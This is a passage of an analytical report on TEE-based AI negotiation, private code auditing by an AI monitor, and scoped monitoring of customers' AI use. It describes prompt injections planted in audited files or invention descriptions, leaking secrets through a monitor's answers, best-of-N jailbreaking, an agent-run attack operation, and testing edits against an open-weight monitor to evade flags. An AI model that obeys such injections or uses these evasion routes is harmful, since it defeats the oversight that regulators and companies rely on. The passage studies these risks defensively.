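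The appendix also estimates the limit in dollars. It assumes five cloud providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret, and a 0.5% chance of detecting a breach at one provider. It also assumes that a three-way conspiracy is as easy to notice as nine separate breaches. The penalty is the future profit a provider would lose, which the appendix puts at $7.5 billion. These assumptions, which Stephenson and colleagues call "somewhat ad hoc", give a limit of about $1 billion. If a three-way conspiracy were only as noticeable as three separate breaches, the same formula would give about $340 million, and for a single provider about $38 million.

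The single-provider figure may be the most relevant one for language models. The buyer's agent has to read the invention to judge it. Running the model across several TEEs under MPC is far too slow at present, so one TEE would have to assemble the whole secret, and breaching that TEE would be enough to expose it. The penalty also deters only those who would suffer it, such as a cloud company that would lose customers, and not a foreign intelligence service or a departing employee.

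In the model, a seller whose invention is worth more than the limit reveals only a part worth the limit. This makes sense for a collection of separate techniques, but it would not help much with a manufacturing process that is useless without its last step.

### When an agent gets the price wrong

A cap on the buyer's budget and a minimum price for the seller limit the harm from the agents' mistakes. In the example, the buyer's agent should offer 0.6. If it mistakenly offers 0.55, the seller's agent refuses, and both sides get what they would have had without the TEE. If it tries to offer 0.9, the cap reduces the offer to 0.75, the correct price for the most valuable invention possible, and the buyer gains 0.05 instead of losing 0.1.

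The cap is less useful for cheap inventions. One worth 0.2 should cost 0.15 in this example, but the agent could still pay as much as 0.75 for it. The minimum price, meanwhile, blocks half of all deals if errors are equally likely in both directions, however small the errors, because half of the offers fall below it. Many of those deals would have been worth making, since the seller in the example gains from any price above 0.4. A more lenient minimum would save some of them but might encourage low offers.

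Stephenson and colleagues calculate how large the errors can become before the buyer loses money on average. When the seller's share is 60%, the buyer can tolerate errors of up to 0.4 in either direction without a cap and up to 0.6 with one. When the share is 75%, the limits are 0.25 without a cap and about 0.29 with one, so the cap adds little when the seller has good alternatives. At the largest errors the model allows, which are twice the seller's share, the buyer's average profit is (6 − 11θ)/24, where θ is that share. This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, which requires that the seller could realise less than an eleventh of the value alone.

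So the mechanism tolerates errors very well when inventors can do almost nothing without an investor, and moderately well otherwise. This assumes that the errors are random and average zero. A seller who hid a prompt injection in the description of the invention would push the price up every time, and the buyer would in effect pay their whole budget.

The model also assumes that revealing more can only raise the price, so no seller has a reason to hold anything back. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows why this is doubtful. In its example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises the estimate to 40%, but a further piece lowers it to 20%. For instance, the event might be that a new drug works, and the pieces a promising trial and a disappointing one. A seller whose pay depends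 on how useful the information looks after inspection will show only the promising trial. The buyer's agent can read everything in the TEE and still overpay, because the seller left out the disappointing trial.

They propose letting the buyer's agent shop for information about the offer before deciding whether to accept it. The agent would again forget whatever it does not buy. A rival laboratory could then sell it the results of the disappointing trial. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for this kind of market. Such a market can help only if someone other than the seller has the missing information.

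### Whether agents use the protection

Under the NDAI model, a rational seller's agent reveals everything once it is inside a secure TEE. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, found that language models often don't. They first built a prototype app that checked whether two people were compatible and kept their profiles private unless they matched, but the profiles varied too much for reliable scoring. They then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which players win largely through alliances, and treated the players' intended moves as the secrets. In one version, players could negotiate in a protected zone that revealed nothing unless they reached a pact. The researchers expected more and stronger alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

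Bottazzi and Park suspected that the agents did not recognise when they were safe. A language model works the same way inside a TEE as on an ordinary server, so it can judge whether it is safe only from the text it is given. They therefore varied that text. Ten models played the seller's agent for ten inventions in four scenarios, with five repetitions each. The results include all but one of the 2,000 planned runs. Every prompt summarised the NDAI idea and asked the agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. A buyer's agent then requested the full technical details.

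In the first scenario, the agent read in its prompt that there was no TEE and that messages might leak. In the second, it read that a TEE protected the conversation but received no evidence of this. In the other two, it read the same claim and had to call a verification tool, which returned a passed or failed attestation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing every detail.

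| Seller's model | No TEE | Claim only | Attestation passed | Attestation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
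| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| **Mean** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

An unverified claim of security raised average disclosure by nearly half, and a passed attestation added very little to that. The average barely moved because large changes in individual models offset each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed far more after a passed check, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 70% less than they had after the claim alone. After a failed check, all ten models revealed less than when the prompt had admitted that there was no TEE. This is sensible, since an environment falsely described as secure is more suspicious than one openly described as insecure.

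Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. The results on danger are convincing, but those on safety are harder to interpret because a low score could have causes other than distrust. An agent told to balance disclosure against leaks might reasonably hold back details in its first reply and reveal them later, and the experiment scored only one reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored zero in at least half of their runs with a passed attestation. They may have been refusing, or using the reply to report the check and ask how to proceed.

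The set-up also had no real TEE, and the tool returned invented answers. Bottazzi and Park chose this partly to save money and partly because a real TEE would have hidden the replies they wanted to score. One of the ten models tested also served as the judge. These limitations do not account for the sharp drop after a failed check, but they are a reason for some caution about the differences between individual models.

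It is also unclear how much an agent's own awareness that it is running securely needs to matter. Anyone who controls what the agent reads could fake a passed check as easily as a claim of security, so a model that gives little weight to either is not obviously wrong. The inventor is better placed to check the attestation and can do so before sending the secret. The agent's instructions could then be to disclose everything. Such instructions might remove much of the variation between models, but Bottazzi and Park did not test them.

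### Rivals with something to hide

Rivals who are not buying or selling anything can have a similar problem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing territory. One is stronger than its opponent thinks, and could avoid a war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the opponent could then attack. Because of this bundling problem, the strong country refuses the inspection, the opponent offers too little, and they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

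*Conditional Recall* describes a scenario in which a general from each side tours the other's bases, negotiates on the basis of what they saw, and then forgets it. Human generals can't do this, but agents in a TEE might. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that rivals could in theory do without an intermediary. Each side submits a program that can respond to the other's program. If the other side has submitted the agreed program, the program reveals its own side's information and carries out the peaceful deal, which includes not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each side at least as well off, on average, as it would be under the worst punishment. The theorem assumes that both sides can bind themselves completely and prove that what they disclose is true,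 which no government can do today.

AI companies that might agree to pause development face a milder version of the problem. A company may be willing to stop for six months if its competitors do, but saying so could reveal how far along it is, or how much it would concede. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes an open arrangement in which a developer pauses some of its work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. A mediator inside a TEE, still only a conceptual sketch, could let companies explore a pause more discreetly. Each would submit encrypted conditions, and a language model would look for terms that satisfy them all. The companies would learn the terms if it found any, and otherwise only that there was no deal.

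With only two companies, a company that offered to pause for six months if its rival did the same would learn from a "no deal" result that the rival would not. With five companies, it could not tell which of the others had refused. A company could also submit offers it does not mean, to find out what the others would accept. Making any resulting deal binding would discourage this, but a pause is harder to enforce than a sale. In an NDAI agreement, the TEE exchanges the invention and the payment at once, whereas a pause requires somebody to verify the companies' conduct for months.

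The mediator also depends on what the companies tell it. Given the right evidence, it could in principle check how much computing power a company has, but not the longest pause its directors would secretly accept. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a neutral AI mediator, among other designs. It says that, because of impossibility theorems, parties will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their position unless the mediator gives up many good deals. Forethought also considers the security needed for high-stakes negotiations unachievable today, and suggests starting with matters as minor as the office thermostat.

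It also warns that AI companies could use such tools to collude against the rest of society. Competitors who privately agree to slow down might also agree on prices, and a mediator that deletes records of failed talks would delete evidence that a competition authority might need.

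## Auditing private code with yes-or-no questions

In Google's version of the password audit, the regulator gets one fixed question and one answer. Human reviewers rarely work that way, because they use what they find in one file to decide where to look next. In April 2026, Rowstron, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposed a system called Agentic Witnessing that lets the regulator ask a limited series of questions, choosing each one based on the last answer. The AI monitor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron built a prototype and tested it on 21 published research systems.

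The audit uses three software agents. The watched party runs the prover, which holds the files and supplies them on request. The relying party runs the verifier, which breaks a broad question, such as whether a firm stores passwords safely, into narrow ones. The auditor is the AI monitor, which runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and whose source code both parties can read beforehand.

### One audit from start to finish

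Suppose the firm agrees to let the regulator audit its login code.

1. The prover signs a ticket that sets the limits for the session, for example 40 questions from the verifier and 50 requests to the prover for each question. A timestamp and a nonce tie the ticket to this one session.
2. The prover starts the auditor in a TEE. The hardware attests to the auditor's program, to a public key the auditor has just created and to the ticket.
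3. The prover hashes every file and sends the auditor a signed list of the fingerprints.
4. The prover gives the verifier a signed token for the session. The verifier checks the attestation and opens its own encrypted connection to the auditor.
5. The verifier sends a numbered, signed question. To answer it, the auditor can ask the prover to list the files, search them or send one. It hashes every file it receives and aborts the audit if the fingerprint doesn't match the list.
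6. The auditor reaches a verdict, and a hard-coded filter blocks anything except the four permitted words.
7. The prover signs the verdict together with a fingerprint of all the evidence so far. The auditor adds the question, signs the result and sends it to the verifier as a public record.
8. When the verifier has finished, the auditor compiles a private record with every question, everything it read and its reasons for each answer. Both sides receive a copy, but only the prover has the key to open it.

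The fingerprint in step 7 comes from a hash chain. It starts with *H*<sub>0</sub>, the hash of the file list's fingerprint and the ticket. After each request *q*<sub>i</sub> and reply *a*<sub>i</sub>, the prover and the auditor both compute

*H*<sub>i</sub> = Hash(*H*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *q*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *a*<sub>i</sub>),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing one early reply would change every later fingerprint. The two agents also exchange signatures on the chain as they go, so neither can later produce a different history of the audit.

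### What forty answers can reveal

With four possible answers to each question, 40 questions can produce 4<sup>40</sup> different series of answers. The verifier learns only which of these series it received, so the leakage bound is

log<sub>2</sub>(4<sup>40</sup>) = 40 × log<sub>2</sub>(4) = 40 × 2 = 80 bits.

A hostile verifier could try to read out an encryption key by asking whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. The limit on questions works well against this if the key has 256 bits, because even if each answer revealed two bits, 176 would remain unknown, far too many to guess.

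Shorter secrets are less safe. A verifier that learned 80 bits of a 128-bit key would have 48 left to guess, which is about 280 trillion combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. To learn those 80 bits, it would have to make the auditor use "unsure" and "error" as code words, which it might not manage. But a password of eight random lower-case letters holds only about 38 bits, so 38 true-or-false questions could extract it.

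The bound does not protect a secret that is itself a yes-or-no fact. If the firm's login page has an unfixed security hole, a single question can reveal it. Rowstron suggests, as an extension, that the prover could approve each question before the auditor answers it. That would protect such secrets better than any budget.

The information revealed also adds up across sessions. Four sessions could reveal 320 bits, enough for the 256-bit key, and two regulators could pool their answers. The auditor can't keep a running total because it retains nothing between sessions, so the firm has to keep count itself and stop issuing tickets when the total gets too high.

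The calculation also leaves out timing. When Rowstron audited the prototype's own code, simple questions took from 16 seconds to about two minutes, and a patient verifier might infer something from the difference. Making every answer take 20 minutes would prevent this, but 40 questions would then take more than 13 hours. The prototype doesn't add this delay.

### Twenty-one published systems

The main test came from academic publishing, where reviewers want to know whether a paper's code does what the paper describes. Rowstron chose 21 papers with public code, mostly from major computer systems conferences, and treated the code as private. The verifier, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview for reasoning, received each paper and five broad questions.

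Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model. The verifier asked 38 narrow questions per audit on average. Seven audits used more than 40 questions, so they would have exceeded the suggested budget for one session. The longest used 54 questions, which would raise the leakage bound to 108 bits.

As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with the wrong paper, picked at random from the same set.

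| Broad question | Answers with the right paper | Answers with a wrong paper | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
| Is there good evidence that this code produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
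| Is all the cryptography implemented correctly? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

With a wrong paper, all 42 answers about the match between paper and code were "no", as they should have been. With the right paper, five of those answers were not "yes", and Rowstron's own inspection suggested they were correct. For example, the code for one system lacked the Linux kernel changes it needs to work. In another case, the experiment scripts were missing, although the paper mentioned a separate branch of the repository for reproducing its results. The auditor was right about the files it had, but it probably didn't have all the relevant evidence.

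The questions about completeness, quality and cryptography concern only the code, which was the same in both rounds, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, which matches these counts only if the denominator is all 105 answers, including the 42 that the control was meant to turn into "no".

Rowstron thinks the answers that changed were borderline, and suggests asking the verifier for probabilities instead of one word. That explanation is plausible for a choice between "production" and "prototype". It is less reassuring for cryptography, the question most like the password audit, where five of the eight changes went straight from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The wrong papers may have led the verifier to ask worse questions. Without a repeat using the right papers, it is hard to tell how much of the change was random.

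For a second opinion, Rowstron gave Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, full access to the code, the papers and the verdicts. It disagreed with 11 answers, all on the more subjective questions. For instance, the verifier had concluded that one system came with no documentation and no list of the software it depends on, but Gemini CLI found both. In three other cases, the verifier had reported faulty cryptography where Gemini CLI found no cryptography. If Gemini CLI was right, these were false positives.

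This check probably missed some errors. Both systems used Gemini models, which may make the same mistakes, and Gemini CLI had access to the answers it was checking. Rowstron did not verify every finding by hand.

### Smaller mismatches

A paper about a different system is easy to recognise as the wrong one. A firm that mishandles passwords would more likely submit its real login code, with the problem in a line or two. Rowstron reports one encouraging case of this kind, in which an early draft of the paper described the limit on questions before anyone had programmed it, and the audit found that the limit was missing from the code.

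Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, tested whether AI models could find small mismatches between papers and their code. They collected 92 real mismatches from reproduction studies and from complaints users posted about published code. In one, the code restricted two values to between 0 and 1, but the paper did not mention this. They gave 22 models the papers and code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92, or 46.7%.

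Models had the most trouble finding things the code did but the paper left out. Across the real mismatches and a larger artificial set, GPT-5 found 70% of the steps in the paper that were missing from the code, but only 52% of the important components in the code that were missing from the paper. A regulator may care more about the second figure, since a firm is unlikely to document that its code writes passwords to a log file.

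Organising the search better helps a good deal. In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had some agents start from the paper and look for matching code, while others started from the code and looked for matching text. With GPT-5.4, this system found 74 of the same 92 mismatches, still missing almost one in five, while a single agent using the same model found 54. About 94% of the system's reports were correct.

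Private code may be harder to audit than these results suggest. Most of the models Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested did worst on the newest papers, which were least likely to be in their training data. When the researchers withheld the papers, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches, probably with help from both memory and notes in the code. Gemini's training data could likewise have included some of Rowstron's 21 public systems, but it would not include a firm's secret code.

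### A local model or a remote one

The auditor can use a local or a remote model. The local version runs a small open-weight model, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, inside the TEE, so the code never leaves it. The remote version sends what the auditor reads to a frontier model on the provider's servers. Rowstron evaluated only the remote version because the stronger models gave better results.

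The prototype hid the code from the verifier but not from Google. The firm can choose a provider it already has a confidentiality agreement with, but then it again depends on a contract to protect its secrets. The regulator also has to trust the provider to run the model it claims to run, because attestation covers only the auditor's own program, which passes the hard part of the work to an outside service.

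How much accuracy is lost by using a local model depends mostly on the model's size. DeepSeek R1 8B, about the size of Rowstron's example, found three of the 92 real mismatches. GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger open-weight model, found 38, close to the 43 found by the best closed models. GPT-OSS 120B's score may be slightly inflated, because a smaller model from the same family graded the answers. In the later test by Liu and colleagues, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 69 and the closed GPT-5.4 found 74.

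The largest open-weight models need several graphics processors. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, its Blackwell generation supports confidential computing across up to eight of them, at up to 98% of normal speed. That is the manufacturer's best figure, but even a much larger slowdown would be tolerable in an hour-long audit. A firm that insists on secrecy is therefore no longer limited to an 8-billion-parameter model as its auditor.

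Rowstron also expects providers to offer frontier models inside TEEs. Google, Anthropic and Apple already have designs for this, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), although outsiders can't easily verify Google's. Anthropic describes its work as research on showing users cryptographically that only trustworthy servers can read their data.

### From the audited files to the running program

Rowstron's test computer lacked the security features of a TEE, so the prototype emulated both the TEE and its attestation. This probably made little difference to the timings, since the model took up 96% to 99% of the measured time. But the experiment provides no evidence about how well real TEE hardware would keep the code secret.

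In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) used real Intel hardware with a much simpler auditor, a program called Bandit that scans Python code for known security problems. Imamura's design also adds a step needed to connect an audit of secret code to the program on the firm's servers. Rowstron's auditor fingerprints the source code, but the servers attest to the finished software, which has its own fingerprint. A second program in a TEE therefore builds the software from the source and signs a certificate that links the two.

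Imamura's prototype produces only the certificate for the audit, not the one for the build. Even if someone built the rest, a firm could still run many audits and show the regulator only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that the relying party specify in advance which audit it wants.

The firm also must not have physical access to the hardware. Imamura cites an attack that extracted the signing keys of current TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000. A firm that kept the machine on its own premises could use such a key to forge a clean audit. Imamura suggests having a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud company, keep the machine. The same precaution makes sense for Agentic Witnessing, where the watched party starts the auditor.

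### A signed record as a deterrent

The auditor has to read the firm's files, including any instructions the firm has hidden in them. Rowstron accepts that such a prompt injection might succeed and produce a clean verdict. The protocol is designed to make the attempt dangerous for the firm. Because the prover fixes the fingerprint of every file at the start, the firm has to plant the text before it knows what the verifier will ask. When the auditor reads the file, the text enters the hash chain, which the prover signs to complete the audit.

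Rowstron checked a formal model of the protocol with two verification tools, TLA+ and Tamarin. In this model, a dishonest prover can't obtain a valid verdict while keeping the planted text out of the signed record. The proof covers only the record-keeping, not whether the auditor would notice or resist the text.

The record is also hard to destroy. The verifier has an encrypted copy. If a court forced the firm to hand over the key, an expert could recompute the hash chain and compare it with the one the prover signed. But the regulator would first need a reason to go to court, and a successful injection produces the same one-word answer as an honest audit, with no explanation that might look suspicious. The firm could also word the injected text as an ordinary comment and later deny any intent to deceive.

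The threat would be more credible if the parties agreed beforehand to open a random sample of the private records. Whoever read them would see parts of the firm's code, so the parties would need a human they both trust, though only for a few audits. Rowstron instead suggests that the verifier use one question to ask whether the files contain a prompt injection. This takes little effort, but the injection may already have misled the model that answers the question.

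The prover has two other ways to interfere. It runs the search tool, so it could leave an incriminating file out of the results. The auditor can detect this if it later opens the file for another reason, but it gets only 50 requests per question, so it can't open every file in a large codebase. The prover also receives each verdict before signing it, and could refuse to sign one it dislikes. The regulator would notice the missing signature, and the two sides could agree in advance to treat a refusal as a failed audit.

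Rowstron reports no experiment with a dishonest prover, and the attempts to extract secrets through the verifier seem to have been basic. When Rowstron audited the prototype's own code, one question was whether anyone had made a high-quality attempt to find out what information the system would give away. The verdict was that someone had tried, but the attempt was poor and used none of the standard attack techniques.

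## Monitoring a customer's AI use within limits both sides have signed

AI companies want to scan their customers' conversations for signs that someone is using a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Banks, hospitals and law firms put confidential material into these conversations, and many of them insist that the AI company keep none of it. Here the customer is the watched party and the AI company is the relying party.

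A customer who accepts scanning for weapons still can't see what else the scan looks for. The monitor is a language model that compares conversations with a written description, so the AI company could widen the scan from nerve agents to political opinions by editing a sentence. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that both sides sign a plan for the scan and that a trusted execution environment (TEE) enforce it. The researchers have built a prototype. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced systems that give customers more control over stored conversations but leave the detection to the AI company.

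### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI company deletes a customer's prompts and the model's responses once the model has answered. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows exceptions where the law requires storage or the company needs it to combat misuse. Anthropic also decides which customers qualify, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort harmful conversations from harmless ones. OpenAI makes a similar promise to eligible customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), but it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse because the law requires it to report them.

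Under ZDR, automated systems can still scan each request as it arrives, but a company that keeps nothing can't compare today's request with yesterday's. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance, an attacker who sent 300 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, and a scanner that checked each request separately couldn't link them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a real operation against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

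For this reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, on 9 June 2026, even from customers with ZDR agreements. Its staff could read a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. The company predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI announced in August that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models.

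### Who holds the logs and who runs the scan

Anthropic changed course within three months. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, and on 23 November it opened a public beta. The conversations must still be stored for 30 days, but the customer can keep them in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan them for patterns across sessions and accounts, and create a report called a Safety Case when they find something suspicious. The report lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer's security team then reads the conversations and reports back. Anthropic gets an alert but can't read the conversations that triggered it.

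OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in much the same way. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI discards the data after each analysis and keeps only a narrowly defined signal giving the category and severity of any abuse. It can act against a customer based on that signal. A customer who thinks the signal is wrong can share the conversation and appeal. OpenAI had explained little else about false positives when The Indian Express published *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* in August. The roll-out began in September, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

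These systems do much to settle who holds the logs, but less to settle what the AI company can scan for. One bank that helped design Anthropic's system says that the bank keeps custody of its data and Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions scans for offensive cyber and biological work and for stolen credentials, but introduces them with the word "including", which leaves room for more. Customers receive the flags, so they would notice a Safety Case about politics. They wouldn't notice an extra scan that reported only to Anthropic unless they could check what the scanning software does. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, which would make a secret scan harder to arrange but also brings back a third party that the customer has to trust.

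Leaving the review to the customer works well against a thief with stolen credentials or an employee acting alone, because the customer wants to stop them too. If the customer itself is misusing the AI, it would be reviewing its own conduct. Anthropic would still have the alert but couldn't check the customer's explanation.

### How a signed plan limits the scan

Suppose a drug company will let its AI supplier look for attempts to make biological weapons, but not for unannounced products or employees' opinions of management. Under verifiably-scoped monitoring, the company and its supplier would proceed as follows.

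1. The two sides sign a plan that fixes the permitted categories of question, the format of the answers and, for statistics, the smallest group that an answer may describe.
2. The TEE creates a pair of keys, one for encrypting data and one for decrypting them. It publishes the encryption key with its attestation. It seals the decryption key to its own chip and program, so that only the same program, freshly started on the same chip, can recover it.
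3. The AI company encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores only the encrypted version, which it can't read.
4. When the company wants to run a scan, it sends the TEE the signed plan, the encrypted conversations and its questions about them.
5. The TEE compares each question with the plan and rejects any that fall outside the agreed scope without running them.
6. It runs the remaining questions, filters the results and releases only what the plan permits.

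Both sides must sign any change to the scope. This protects the drug company only to the extent that it can do without the model, because the AI company could make signing a condition of access.

The arrangement isn't strictly ZDR, since the encrypted conversations still exist and a flaw in the TEE could expose them. The decryption key is sealed to the program's fingerprint, which changes with any update, even a security fix. A new version therefore couldn't read older conversations unless the plan provided a way to hand over the key.

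In the password audit, the firm could choose which files the monitor saw. The drug company can't choose which conversations the monitor sees, because the AI company records them. Completeness is therefore a smaller problem for the relying party. The customer still has a version of it, because the TEE can prove which scans ran inside it but not that no others ran elsewhere. The AI company's servers have to read each conversation to answer it, and nothing in the protocol stops them from saving an unencrypted copy at that moment or running another scan on it.

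The AI company could close much of this gap by running its main model inside a TEE as well. OpenAI started testing this with a small group of business customers in November 2026 under the name Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) explains that prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders can verify the hardware's security. Together with a signed plan, this could let a customer check that the server keeps no readable copy and runs only the scan the customer agreed to. Tetali, an OpenAI employee, makes the general case for building safety checks on encryption and attestation in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

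| | Anthropic's June 2026 policy | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | Verifiably-scoped monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | In the customer's cloud storage | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | With the AI company, encrypted |
| Who or what can read them | Automated systems, and approved staff in limited cases | The customer and automated scans | The customer and automated scans | The program in the TEE |
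| Who decides what the scan looks for | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both sides |
| What the AI company learns from a flag | Potentially the whole conversation | An alert and metadata | Category and severity | Whatever the plan permits |
| Stage | In force since June 2026 | Public beta | Early roll-out | Prototype |

### An example plan, node by node

The prototype represents a plan as a graph of steps, or nodes. Some nodes run ordinary Python code, which both sides sign word for word. Others run a named open-weight model that must apply a written standard. In the example plan, a user, Alice, submits her chat messages, and a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, submits the questions it wants to ask about them.

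Node 0, the scope check, compares OpenBrain's question with the company's published monitoring policy and returns VALID or INVALID. If the result is INVALID, nothing else runs. Alice doesn't see the question, which helps OpenBrain if it fears that wrongdoers would use the wording to avoid detection. But she has to rely on a model to recognise a question worded to look as if it fits the policy when it doesn't. For example, OpenBrain might ask for conversations "hostile to health authorities, as a possible sign of a planned biological attack". That would include many ordinary political conversations, and a model could plausibly return either result. The two sides could avoid this problem by signing the exact question, if OpenBrain is willing to reveal it.

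Node 1 applies the approved question to Alice's messages. The example uses a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters.

Nodes 2 and 3 inspect the result before it leaves the TEE. Fixed code searches it for patterns that look like personal information and enforces a minimum group size. A further check compares it with the policy. OpenBrain sees the result only if the outcome is VALID.

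In the demonstration, OpenBrain may ask only what share of Alice's conversations concern work and what share are personal. If Alice uploads 100 conversations and 90 concern work, OpenBrain learns the numbers 90 and 10. The minimum group size is three, so if only two conversations were personal, the filter should withhold that count.

Fixed code suits this job because no wording in a conversation can change what the code does. But a minimum group size doesn't fully protect Alice. If OpenBrain asks the same question about 100 of her conversations and later about those 100 plus a new one, it can compare the two counts to tell which kind of conversation the new one was. The plan would also have to limit repeated questions.

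A minimum group size would also defeat the purpose of a scan for misuse. An AI company needs to know of even a single conversation about growing anthrax, and a minimum of three would hide it. The scan could instead output one bit for the whole batch, showing whether it contains anything harmful. That would reveal almost nothing about a million conversations, but it wouldn't identify the harmful ones. One bit per conversation would identify them, but would raise the upper bound on leakage to a million bits.

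The two sides can negotiate these choices much as they would a contract, with one drafting and the other editing. The wording of a prompt is harder to settle, because neither side knows how the model will apply it to new conversations. The prototype includes a tool for comparing prompts by their false positives and false negatives. Its results are reliable only if the sample conversations are similar to the customer's, and a drug company's internal chats probably don't resemble many public ones.

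### Appealing against a false alarm

When the monitor flags a harmless conversation, the customer needs a way to clear itself without showing the conversation to the AI company. The protocol gives the customer a limited time to submit a small correction that removes the flag, such as fixing a typo that made a harmless word look alarming, or to have the monitor answer a further question. For example, the monitor might flag a plan to "kill" a public figure when the name is the drug company's code name for a product it wants to discontinue. A question about the drug company's product list would clear this up. The TEE handles both kinds of appeal under signed prompts, which prevents the customer from using an appeal to smuggle data out and the AI company from using one to widen the scan.

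The protocol's designers argue that this can resolve almost any dispute, because a flagged party will have evidence to clear itself if and only if the flag is wrong. They conclude that an oversensitive monitor is acceptable. The argument is convincing for misunderstandings like the code name, but much less so when innocence depends on intent. A toxicologist who asks how long a toxin survives in air may be writing a safety assessment or planning an attack, and the conversation could look the same in both cases. If she is innocent but never wrote down why she asked, she has no document to prove it.

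In other cases the evidence exists but the customer can't find it, perhaps because the employee has left or because an AI agent sent the request without recording a reason. The customer may also withhold evidence that is more sensitive than the accusation. A law firm, for example, might accept a false flag rather than submit a client's privileged file to a machine it doesn't control.

Guilty parties can also supply evidence. Someone willing to build a weapon is presumably also willing to forge a memo about a safety assessment, and a monitor sealed inside a TEE can't contact the colleague who supposedly requested it. Small corrections are especially easy to abuse, since changing one alarming word may remove a flag without making the conversation any more innocent.

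To discourage repeated attempts, the TEE keeps a public ledger for each plan, to which it can add entries but not remove them. The ledger records every rejected question and every appeal, whether it succeeds or fails. For a successful appeal, a model inside the TEE adds a summary of a few words, for example that the customer corrected a misspelled name. Someone searching for a loophole would leave a long row of failures in the ledger, while an honest customer would leave an occasional appeal that succeeded at once.

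The ledger can only expose customers who search publicly for an edit that works. As in the password audit, a dishonest customer can test edits on its own copy of an open-weight monitor and file only the one that works. Its ledger would then look like an honest customer's. Honest customers also lose some privacy, because anyone can see how often they have had to appeal, and each summary releases a few words of free text about private data.

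### A thousand false alarms for ten real threats

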